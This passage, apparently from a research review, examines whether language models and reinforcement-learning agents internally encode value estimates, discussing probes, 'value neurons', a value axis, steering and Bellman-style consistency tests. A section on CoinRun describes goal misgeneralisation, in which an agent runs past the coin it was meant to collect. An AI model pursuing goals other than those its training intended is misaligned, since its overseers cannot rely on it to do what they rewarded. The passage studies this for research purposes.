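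Their construction only evaluates a fixed policy. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), Liang and Lai extended it to methods that also improve the policy, including actor-critic. They proved that a transformer trained to imitate these updates converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a weighted TD update with softmax attention, the standard kind. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a single layer repeats the update by writing out intermediate results and reading them back.

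These results suggest that Llama could use TD learning, but they don't show that it does. Wang and colleagues trained their network to estimate value from prompts already arranged in columns, whereas Llama learned to predict ordinary text. If Llama used their method, the TD error for an old step should keep changing from block to block as the values settle. A feature in one block that follows the latest error doesn't show that these changes occur.

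### Learning from rewards by other means

Some transformers learn from rewards without anything like TD learning. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to choose the best action in unfamiliar environments after reading a record of exploration in them. In grids, it performed almost perfectly after a single encounter with the reward, and did better than Q-learning agents trained on the same record. A linear probe could also decode the value of the current state accurately.

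That value was misleading, because the probe did even better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves available. Other probes and ablations suggested that the network places the states on a map, works out the direction of the goal and moves that way. In branching mazes, where straight-line distance does not indicate the route, the probe could read value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, too few to guide the network through the maze. There, the network seemed to mark remembered steps on the path to the reward and look up the right action when it reached one of those places. It still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to intermediate states on the route, which also counts against step-by-step planning at the moment of choice.

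Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) question whether rewards matter much in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They gave language models the models' own earlier attempts at programming problems and science tasks, with a score for each. Performance improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, randomised them or left them out. They also tested six models on programming problems using fixed sets of earlier attempts. The model improved and did better with true scores than with either reversed or random ones in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. It improved without this advantage for true scores in 133 combinations and didn't improve in 213.

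The scores did affect the models' outputs. A high score made one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, more likely to reproduce an attempt, and a low score made it less likely, as expected under reinforcement learning. But the largest effect of adding a score was about 14% of the effect of showing a failed attempt. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate what is in the prompt. They did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters.

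Their result doesn't contradict the one for Llama, because the tasks differ. An earlier program contains useful code whatever its score, and a model already has strong expectations about how to write programs. In the two-step task, "left" and "right" are uninformative without the points, so Llama could not have improved by imitating its early random choices. Tasks like this, where a model stops improving if the rewards are removed, are better for finding TD errors about value.

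## Value estimates in language models that reason

A language model that learns from scores in its prompt gets feedback after every attempt, but one that works through a maths problem gets none until it has finished. A grader then marks the answer right (1) or wrong (0). The value of a half-finished answer is therefore the chance that the model, continuing from there, will end up correct:

V(s) = P(correct at the end | s)

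Researchers can estimate the value V(s) of a half-finished answer s by sampling. If a model continues the answer ten times and seven of the results are right, the value is about 0.7. With no reward before the end and no discount, the Bellman equation requires V(s) to equal the average value after the next token, or after the next paragraph.

### Confidence, difficulty and progress

Three other quantities correlate with value and are easy to mistake for it.

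Difficulty is a property of the question. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, a difficulty signal stays at 0.6 throughout the answer, while the value drops towards zero once the model makes a mistake it will not correct. Progress is the share of the work already done, and it increases even when the result will be wrong.

Confidence is how sure the model is of its current answer. Suppose the model starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question but will be 90% sure of one answer after some reasoning, and that it is right 90% of the time when it is that sure. Its confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the value is 0.9 from the start because the grader scores only the final answer.

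A Bellman test would catch two of these, confidence and progress, because both rise predictably in the example and value must not. The difficulty signal is harder to catch because it never changes, so its TD error is zero until the last step. On the last step the error is 0.4 after a right answer and −0.6 after a wrong one, and these average to zero over many answers to the same question. To find the problem, the test has to compare finished answers that look right with finished answers that look wrong.

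### A probe trained on TD errors

Guowei Xu, Mert Yuksekgonul and James Zou searched for value estimates in several language models in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Their probe is a small two-layer network that reads one layer's activations after each token. They trained it to minimise the sum of squared TD errors over the whole answer, with a discount of 0.99999 per token.

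Xu and colleagues chose this loss because a probe trained directly on the final result could rely on fixed properties of the question. But the loss as written doesn't favour the correct values over a difficulty signal. For the problem that the model solves 60% of the time, the difficulty signal has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, all of it on the last step. If we ignore the tiny discount, the correct values have the same average total, spread over more steps. A probe that smooths out the changes in value can get a lower loss than either, as in the earlier example of double sampling. Standard TD learning avoids this by treating the next value as a fixed target during each update.

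With either version, some of the consistency comes from training the probe, so smooth readings are weak evidence that the model's signal is consistent. A more informative test would be to train a probe on final results alone and then measure its TD errors on new answers.

In their main evaluation, Xu and colleagues used only the probe's reading at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher reading than one it gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. They then removed the probe inputs with the smallest weights. The AUC hardly fell even when less than 1% of the layer's units remained, and they call these remaining units "value neurons". This held for maths, science, coding and instruction-following questions.

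At the start of an answer, however, value and difficulty are the same, since both equal the model's success rate on the question. The value neurons' AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both datasets. The value neurons were read from layers 2 to 4, before the model has done much computation on the problem, so their readings may partly reflect surface features of the question.

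On another set of maths problems, the AUC at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8. The signal there may include information about how the answer went. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would separate that information from the question's difficulty.

### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they removed random units, units chosen by a probe trained to predict the next token, and units chosen by Wanda, a method for deciding which parts of a network to prune. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal on MATH500, a standard maths test. With nothing removed, the model solves 75.2% of the problems.

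| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The model needs these units for maths, but they might carry something other than value. The next-token probe is a weaker control than it looks, because the model produces every answer by predicting the next token. If the probe had found the units the model uses for this, removing them should have done damage. Units chosen by a probe for question length or topic would be a better control.

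To check whether the units are specific to reward, Xu and colleagues repeated the layer 2 removal on other tests. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K (school maths) and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC (multiple-choice science). It changed little on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions.

This could be because reasoning depends on value and recall doesn't, or because the removal does general damage that builds up over long answers. If the removal gave every token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a solution of 1,000 tokens would fail 63% of the time and a factual answer of ten tokens only 1% of the time. Testing a long task that needs no judgement about success, such as copying text, would help distinguish the two explanations.

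Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with the few that have unusually large activations in most language models. Removing several known kinds of outlier in layer 2 lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2, so these outliers don't explain the whole effect in that layer. Xu and colleagues credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

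The value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning. A little under half of the top 1% in the original Qwen-2.5-7B were also in the top 1% in each of two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But units with unusually large activations would probably also stay in the same place.

### "Dopamine neurons" and the choice of the next paragraph

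A second probe in the same study has better labels. Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from every paragraph break. The share of correct continuations estimates the value at that point, and the change from one break to the next is the TD error. They trained a probe to predict this error from the paragraph's average activations. Again, a small share of units was enough for the prediction, and they named these units "dopamine neurons".

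In the paper's examples, a single unit in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake, but the overall relationship is much looser. In one model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the TD errors averaged 0.28 across layers, counting only paragraphs whose estimated error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. That threshold gave the highest correlation of the four tested. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15.

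Noise in the labels may account for some of this. If the researchers sampled eight continuations at each break and the true value stayed at 0.5, the estimated TD error would still exceed 0.3 in about a fifth of cases.

The most convincing result comes from using the probe to choose between paragraphs. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, and the probe selected the one with the highest predicted TD error. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. All four candidates continue the same answer to the same question, so a signal for difficulty would not help choose between them. The probe must have picked up something about which continuation was more likely to succeed. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes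 without the probe.

Xu and colleagues used TD errors as a training loss and as labels, but did not test whether a separately obtained value signal satisfies the Bellman equation from step to step.

### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Nick Jiang, Isaac Kauvar and Jack Lindsey built a value signal without training a probe. They define value as the chance that the model's current strategy will achieve its goal. This differs slightly from the definition above, because a model can drop a failing strategy and still end up correct.

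Jiang and colleagues started from 300 conversations written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. In each one, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after every attempt. Once the player discovers the rule, it satisfies it at the first attempt from then on. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on these texts and took the first paragraph after the discovery. They subtracted the average activations over the tokens before the dash from the average over the tokens after it, then averaged this difference over all conversations. They call the resulting direction in the activations the value axis. A text's reading is the average cosine similarity between its activations and this direction.

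On 25 held-out rules, the axis separated tokens before the rule was satisfied from tokens after it with an AUC above 0.95. The high AUC is only limited evidence that the axis tracks value. Tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph, so a signal for position would also score well. The player had also worked out and announced the rule before the dash, so its chance of success was already high and a correct value estimate would have risen earlier. The contrast may mostly capture whether the player has done what the task requires.

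Evidence from other tasks is more useful. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, and then asked it whether it thought its answer was correct. Readings along the axis just before its reply distinguished cases where it would usually say yes from those where it would usually say no, with an AUC above 0.75. This links the axis to the model's stated confidence, but the model may be wrong about whether its answer is correct.

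Readings were also lower in answers where the model backtracked, using words such as "Wait" or "Actually", and they dropped sharply just before it did so. A signal of confidence in the current approach would naturally drop there, but the value might not. Suppose an unnoticed mistake leaves a 30% chance of a correct final answer, and noticing it raises the chance to 70%. The value then rises as confidence in the approach falls. The model's own estimate of the value could still fall if it had not suspected a mistake and had expected to succeed. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the backtracking would show whether the true value rises or falls.

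The coding results also suggest that the axis measures something other than expected success. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with altered versions. The correct versions had higher readings on average. The difference was largest for programs with shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations), followed by programs whose variable names had been shortened to single letters (0.69). Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. Renaming variables normally leaves a program working, while a bug makes it fail, so a measure of expected success should change with the bug but not with the names. The axis seems to partly reflect how well written the code looks.

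Steering along the direction changes behaviour. Adding it to the activations made Qwen more likely to say that an answer would be correct, and less likely to agree when asked whether it was incorrect. It also made Qwen backtrack less and write shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. One would expect these changes from raising and lowering confidence. According to *The Value Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) found a "functional welfare axis" in models trained with reinforcement learning, and steering along it has similar effects.

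### Training a model to prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training can change what the axis responds to. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has no explicit value estimate. The preferred word had the highest reading of the options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

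The increase also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word, but not when the word was in the user's message. This suggests that the axis reflects the model's evaluation of its own output rather than a general preference for the word.

The effect also spread to unrelated work. When the researchers told these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under steering. Using "grapefruit" as a name doesn't make a program more likely to work, so if the axis estimates the chance of solving the problem, training has made that estimate wrong. Alternatively, the axis may combine several goals into one signal, including the one that training instilled. That signal would then fail a Bellman test that counts only correct programs as reward, even if it were consistent for the combined goals.

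Readings on 55,000 real user requests show a similar mixture. The highest came from requests to extract specific information in a fixed format, and some of the lowest came from questions such as "is Taiwan China?". The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, did not show this pattern. The pattern could reflect how hard the requests are for the assistant or how clearly they define success.

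Jiang and colleagues note that most of their work concerns a single model and that they mainly tested situations where they already expected a particular result. They also say that there are many reasonable ways to build such an axis, and that theirs may include quirks of the synthetic conversations. They did not test transitions. That would first require converting the cosine similarities into probabilities of success, for example by fitting them to the final results of many answers.

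### Predicting difficulty to help training

An estimate of a problem's difficulty is useful for setting the baseline in reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO both compare each reward with a baseline, the expected reward. PPO gets it from a critic, and GRPO gets it from the average reward of a group of responses. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, estimate it from the activations of the model they are training.

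The POISE method has the model write two answers to each prompt. For one answer, a linear probe takes the average activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The probe learns to predict the reward of the other answer, so it estimates the model's success rate on the prompt even though it sees activations from only one attempt.

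Choi and colleagues also compute the baseline for each answer from the activations of the other answer. If the probe used activations from the same answer and predicted its reward perfectly, the difference between reward and baseline would always be zero, and the model would learn nothing. On maths problems, a version without this precaution, which used one answer per prompt, reached an average accuracy of 40.7%. The full method reached 50.1%, slightly above the 49.3% of PPO with a separate critic as large as the model.

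The probe's predictions also correlated better with measured success rates than those of critics trained only to predict these rates, in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-4B on one set of maths problems, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic. The probe had an advantage, because it could use an attempted answer while the critics saw only the prompt. Still, a linear readout was enough for models of up to 120 billion parameters, so information about the chance of success is easy to find in their activations.

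Choi and colleagues treat the whole answer as a single action, so there is no next state and the Bellman equation does not constrain the readings within an answer. They mention estimates for individual tokens as future work.

### Progress in a robot model

A robot's task, like a long proof, can go wrong partway through. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They trained a linear probe on successful runs only and labelled each moment with the fraction of the run remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

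This label measures progress. Every run in the training data succeeds, so the chance of success never varies and the probe can't learn it from the labels. A discounted value would depend on the number of steps remaining, whereas the label depends on the fraction of the run remaining. Ten steps from the end, the label is 0.1 in a run of 100 steps and 0.5 in a run of 20 steps, while the discounted value is the same in both. The label also decreases predictably during every run, so it would fail Wentworth's end-reward check by design.

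Bhardwaj and colleagues detect failures by comparing the probe's reading with the share that would normally remain at that time. The monitor raises an alarm if the robot is too far behind schedule. In simulation, the largest lag during a run distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.909, close to the results of methods trained on examples of failure.

Elapsed time may explain some of this. If failed runs continue until the time limit, the expected share remaining keeps falling, so even a probe whose reading never changed would seem to lag further behind. But the readings also matter. With the same schedule, a probe on the activations of π0.5 reached 0.93, while one on the activations of Robometer, a model trained to judge robot videos, reached 0.61.

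Progress and value differed in a task where a real robot arm had to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Once beans have spilled, the value is zero, but the arm can still finish pouring on schedule. The AUC for detecting the moments after a failure was 0.26 on this task, worse than chance, compared with 0.87 for stacking blocks. These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 runs per task, and probes trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the coffee beans.

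### Testing for predictable drift

The closest thing to a Bellman test on reasoning models uses their written output. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that a rational person who expects to be more convinced tomorrow should already be more convinced today. The current belief must equal the average of the possible later beliefs, which is the Bellman expectation equation with no discount and no reward before the end. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

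He and colleagues asked models to reason about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A second language model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, at the beginning and at the end. They then fitted a line to the change in belief:

change = β₁ × (first belief) + β₀

For a rational reasoner, β₁ should be zero. If estimates that start at 0.8 end at 0.85 on average, and estimates that start at 0.2 end at 0.15, β₁ is about 0.17, and the model tends to move further toward the answer it first favored. He et al. found this tendency across models, subjects and prompts. Where the true outcome was known, a higher β₁ was associated with less accurate forecasts.

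These beliefs are about whether the event will happen, not the model's chance of answering correctly, and they come from text instead of activations. But the same regression would work on a value probe or the value axis, with the change in its reading over part of an answer as the dependent variable. A related result supports comparing distant points. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a paper on models that generate a series of answers, proves that if a model's beliefs form a martingale, then, given the answers so far, every later answer has the same probabilities as the next one.

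Noise in a probe pushes β₁ below zero, because a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the probe adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, β₁ is −0.2 even for a perfectly consistent model. A signal that reflects only the difficulty of the problem never changes, so its β₁ is exactly zero, the same as a consistent model's would be without noise.

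Comparing several answers to the same question would deal with the second problem. Halfway through, the reading should be higher in answers from which the model succeeds more often. Xu and colleagues sample continuations at every paragraph break, which gives the success rates for this comparison. The different continuations from one break also provide the independent next steps that double sampling requires.

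## Whether an encoded value drives choice

A linear probe that predicts the winner from a chess network's activations may compute part of that prediction itself. If the activations list the pieces on the board, the probe can add up their worth even if the network never does. Or the network might compute this total but not use it to choose a move. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a value can be computed from the activations, that the network computes it, and that the network uses it to choose moves. A probe's accuracy on new states supports only the first claim.

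### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a flexible probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is given a random label that the probe can only memorise word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

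| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

A control for a value probe should keep any other structure that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in a chain of reasoning by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. In a game, shuffling the returns among states at the same move number would show how much of a value probe's accuracy comes from the move number.

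*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks assume the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels, but activations that clearly identify each word make those labels easy to learn. Control tasks also detect only memorisation. A probe that adds up the pieces looks selective because it follows a general rule that works on new positions and fails on random labels.

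A probe could calculate value itself from the network's encoding of the pieces. Training the same probe on the raw board would reveal this, because the board also lists the pieces. Bush and colleagues used this baseline in Sokoban. Even if a value probe beats the baseline, the network may have computed only some of the quantities needed to calculate value, which the probe then combines. If researchers can identify those quantities, they should also train a probe on them alone.

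Interventions, which test whether a value affects the network's choices, also need a random change of the same size as a control. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves mazes by repeatedly refining its answer. Linear probes predicted with about 90% accuracy whether the network's path was valid and connected start to goal. But removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random directions.

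Results can also differ between training runs of the same agent. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer a simple machine whose internal state they couldn't see. In one task, the agents steered poorly, but a probe could still read the machine's state from their activations. Across five training runs, editing the activations along the decoded direction changed the action as predicted in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the runs, the edits worked no better than random ones.

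A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, since the probe may have found a poor approximation of the signal the network uses. Conversely, a signal can affect the output without being easy to decode. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching some middle-layer activations of an image model changed how many objects it counted, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

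### Action values in a grid and a web shop

Luo and colleagues looked for action values in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and tested whether they could use these values to change the models' choices. One environment, Grid, is a five-by-five map with obstacles. The model sees only the four neighbouring cells, but every prompt lists all the cells seen so far. Qwen-7B reached the goal within 24 steps on 12.6% of maps, GPT-OSS on 54.6% and Qwen-32B on 58.1%. The models often went back and forth between the same cells, and 81% of Qwen-7B's episodes contained such a loop.

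The value of a move in Grid is minus the number of steps left on the shortest path from the next cell, with unseen cells counted as free. A linear probe reads the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

The other environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The model receives a request, searches, clicks on products and earns up to 1 point for a purchase that matches. To estimate the value of each product the model was likely to click on, the researchers sampled 40 continuations after the click and averaged the final rewards. The probe compares the activations at two products' identifiers in the prompt and predicts which product has the higher value.

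The table shows how often the probe and the model's own choice were right in the same state.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, Qwen-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
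| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this pattern value-policy dissociation. The two middle columns are unbalanced partly because the Grid probe was right in about 98% of states or more, which leaves at most about 2% in which only the model could be right. The table therefore mainly shows that the probe picks the better action more often than the model does. In WebShop, the models chose correctly only about half the time, but the researchers had trained only the probe on the correct answers.

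### Why the probe direction steers poorly

Luo and colleagues first tried to change the models' choices by editing activations along the probe's direction. In Grid, they made the smallest edit that would shift the probe's readings by a set amount in favour of the better move. This had little effect on the models' preferences at any layer. Larger edits in the same direction worked at some layers but not consistently.

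Their alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), is based on how activations change when values change. In Grid, the researchers took prompts that reported a new obstacle and made copies in which the same cell was free. For each pair they recorded the change in the four decoded distances, Δv, and the change in activations, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B to minimise

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the last term keeps B small. To favour an action, they chose a desired change in values δv and added Bδv to the activations. In WebShop, the differences came from pairs of products on the same page.

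NVT shifted preferences towards the action favoured by the probe more consistently than the probe direction did, especially in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor a shuffled version of NVT reliably reproduced this pattern.

A network with two activations shows why the directions can differ. Suppose h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, where v is the value and n is irrelevant noise. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1, the activations move by (1, 0). The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). If later layers use only h₁, this edit has half the effect of a natural change in value, and if they use h₁ + h₂, it has none. The probe's direction would be the most efficient one only if later layers also computed h₁ − h₂. The weak effect of edits along the probe's direction therefore suggests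 that the models' later layers don't extract value the way the probe does.

The same problem arises with brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal to cancel noise. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, this turns (1, −1) back into a multiple of (1, 0) if v and n are independent.

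*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found a similar split for truthfulness and sentiment in three other language models. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from one that adjusts for noise to the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes. They adjusted the strength of each edit so that all edits disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was.

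In WebShop, NVT is close to such a plain difference. Each pair of products has a single value difference, so B is proportional to the sum of the pairs' activation differences, each weighted by that pair's value difference. One would expect this direction to steer better than a probe's, whether the underlying concept was value or something else that distinguishes good products from bad ones.

The Grid version has a similar ambiguity. Marking a cell as an obstacle changes the model's map as well as the values of its moves, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that more than value may change. Adding Bδv might therefore make the model act as if a wall blocked the worse move, with no value signal involved. One could check this by subtracting the average effect of obstacles that occupy the same place but leave every distance unchanged.

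Finally, the researchers used the probe to select an action and NVT to push the model towards it throughout an episode.

| Model | Grid success | WebShop reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

These gains show that the probe's information is useful when the policy receives it. However, some of the improvement in Grid may come directly from the probe, because when the model proposed an illegal move, the researchers replaced it with the legal move the probe rated highest. The Grid results also come from only 100 maps, so GPT-OSS's gain was just six maps.

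### Did the models evaluate their options?

The Grid probe may do part of the computation itself. Luo and colleagues found that another linear probe could recover all 25 cells of the known map in 72 to 80% of states. If the activations contain the map, the agent's position and the goal, a probe might learn to approximate path lengths on such a small grid even if the model never computed them.

The researchers' main evidence against this comes from cells where a known obstacle forces a detour. On these cells, a linear probe predicted the remaining distance much better than Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe must therefore use information about obstacles, but it could get that from the map. A stronger baseline would be the same probe trained directly on the map, position and goal, and a more flexible probe on the same inputs would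 be a further check. The WebShop baseline, which counts words shared between the request and the product, has a similar weakness, because a probe on ordinary features of the text might also do well.

The target may also differ from the agent's own value. The shortest path assumes perfect play after the next move, but Qwen-7B rarely reaches the goal, so its chance of success might hardly depend on which move it makes. The target also counts unseen cells as free, although the prompt includes a warning that unknown doesn't mean free. Suppose a four-step route crosses an unseen cell that has a 40% chance of being blocked, and the trip takes ten steps in total if it is. The expected length is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 steps, so a known route of six steps is better, but choosing it would count as a mistake in the table. Such caution can't explain repeated loops, which waste steps under any reasonable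 map. The WebShop target avoids this mismatch because the model's own continuations define it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated values from the agent's choices instead. The study placed GPT-OSS-20B in a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. It fitted a linear value function to the model's activations so that moves to higher-valued states would be more likely. It then combined this function with the agent's beliefs about its location and other facts, which were decoded by probes. Judged by these beliefs, the agent's moves fell short of the best move's value by an average of 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards.

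However, these values describe the agent poorly. In held-out data, they predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the apparent gap may therefore be error in the estimated values. The same method recovered an optimal planner's choices much better, so information about good moves was easier to find than the preferences that governed the agent's moves.

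*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that a probe may capture only part of what determines the model's actions. It replies that one can, without intervening on the model, compare the payoff from acting on the decoded belief with the payoff the model earns. The same reply applies to the results of Luo and colleagues, since someone with access to the activations could choose better than the model. But this doesn't show that the model had evaluated the options.

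A model's written calculations are better evidence than a probe's output that the model can compute values without acting on them, because a probe may do some of the computing itself. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) asked Gemma2 27B to calculate a score for each action from its average reward and how often it had been tried, and then to act on the scores. The paper describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models work out what to do but fail to do it.

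### Actors and critics that generalise differently

An actor-critic agent is built to estimate value, but its actor may not pursue what its critic assigns high value. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its training rewarded.

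The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, and its estimate was highest just before it. But the actor had learned to move right, so the agent kept going and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

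The training levels couldn't show this difference, because each successful episode ended at the coin beside the wall. The critic influenced the actor only through training updates, and a trained PPO actor chooses its moves without using the critic's output.

A Bellman test on the altered levels could reveal the disagreement. Suppose the critic outputs 8 at the wall and 5 beyond it. The agent receives no reward in between, so with a discount close to 1 the TD error is about −3 every time it passes through, and the expectation equation fails. The optimality equation could still hold at the wall, because staying there would keep the value near 8. So the test must also check whether the agent takes the action with the highest expected return according to the critic.

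Changing the training levels can reduce goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how the choice of training levels can prevent the problem.

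*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why actors and critics diverge. In one example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs to know only whether to accept or reject the current part, while the future reward also depends on the parts still to come. An ideal actor could therefore discard most information about value.

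In practice, actors don't discard information about value. When Garcin and colleagues gave PPO agents separate networks for actor and critic, the actor contained 37% more of this information than a shared network did, and the critic contained 41% more. The networks specialised in other ways, with the critic's activations carrying more information about which training level the agent was in and the actor's carrying less. A probe may therefore detect information about value in an actor, as it did in Pong, even if the actor's choices don't depend on it.

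A critic's output is a forecast of the training reward, learned from situations that came up in training. It can show which features the critic associates with reward, but researchers need to observe or intervene on the actor to find out what the actor pursues. The critic is more informative about an agent that uses value estimates to choose moves, as Leela does in its tree search.

An actor can also keep goals from earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object and then retrained many of them on another. Preferences for features of the first object persisted even when the second object lacked them. A critic retrained on the second reward would learn to predict that reward, so its output might not reflect the older preference still guiding the actor.

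## Recovering values from choices and checking them across states

An actor's choices are evidence of what it pursues, even when its critic represents something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) defines it, uses an agent's actions to infer the reward function it is optimising. A value function can then be derived from that reward without looking inside the network.

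Values obtained this way satisfy the Bellman equation because the method computes them from it. Cao and colleagues' theorem also means that the method can fit any behaviour if the reward is unrestricted, so the fit is a test only if the reward is restricted enough that some behaviour would not fit.

### Assumptions that narrow down the reward

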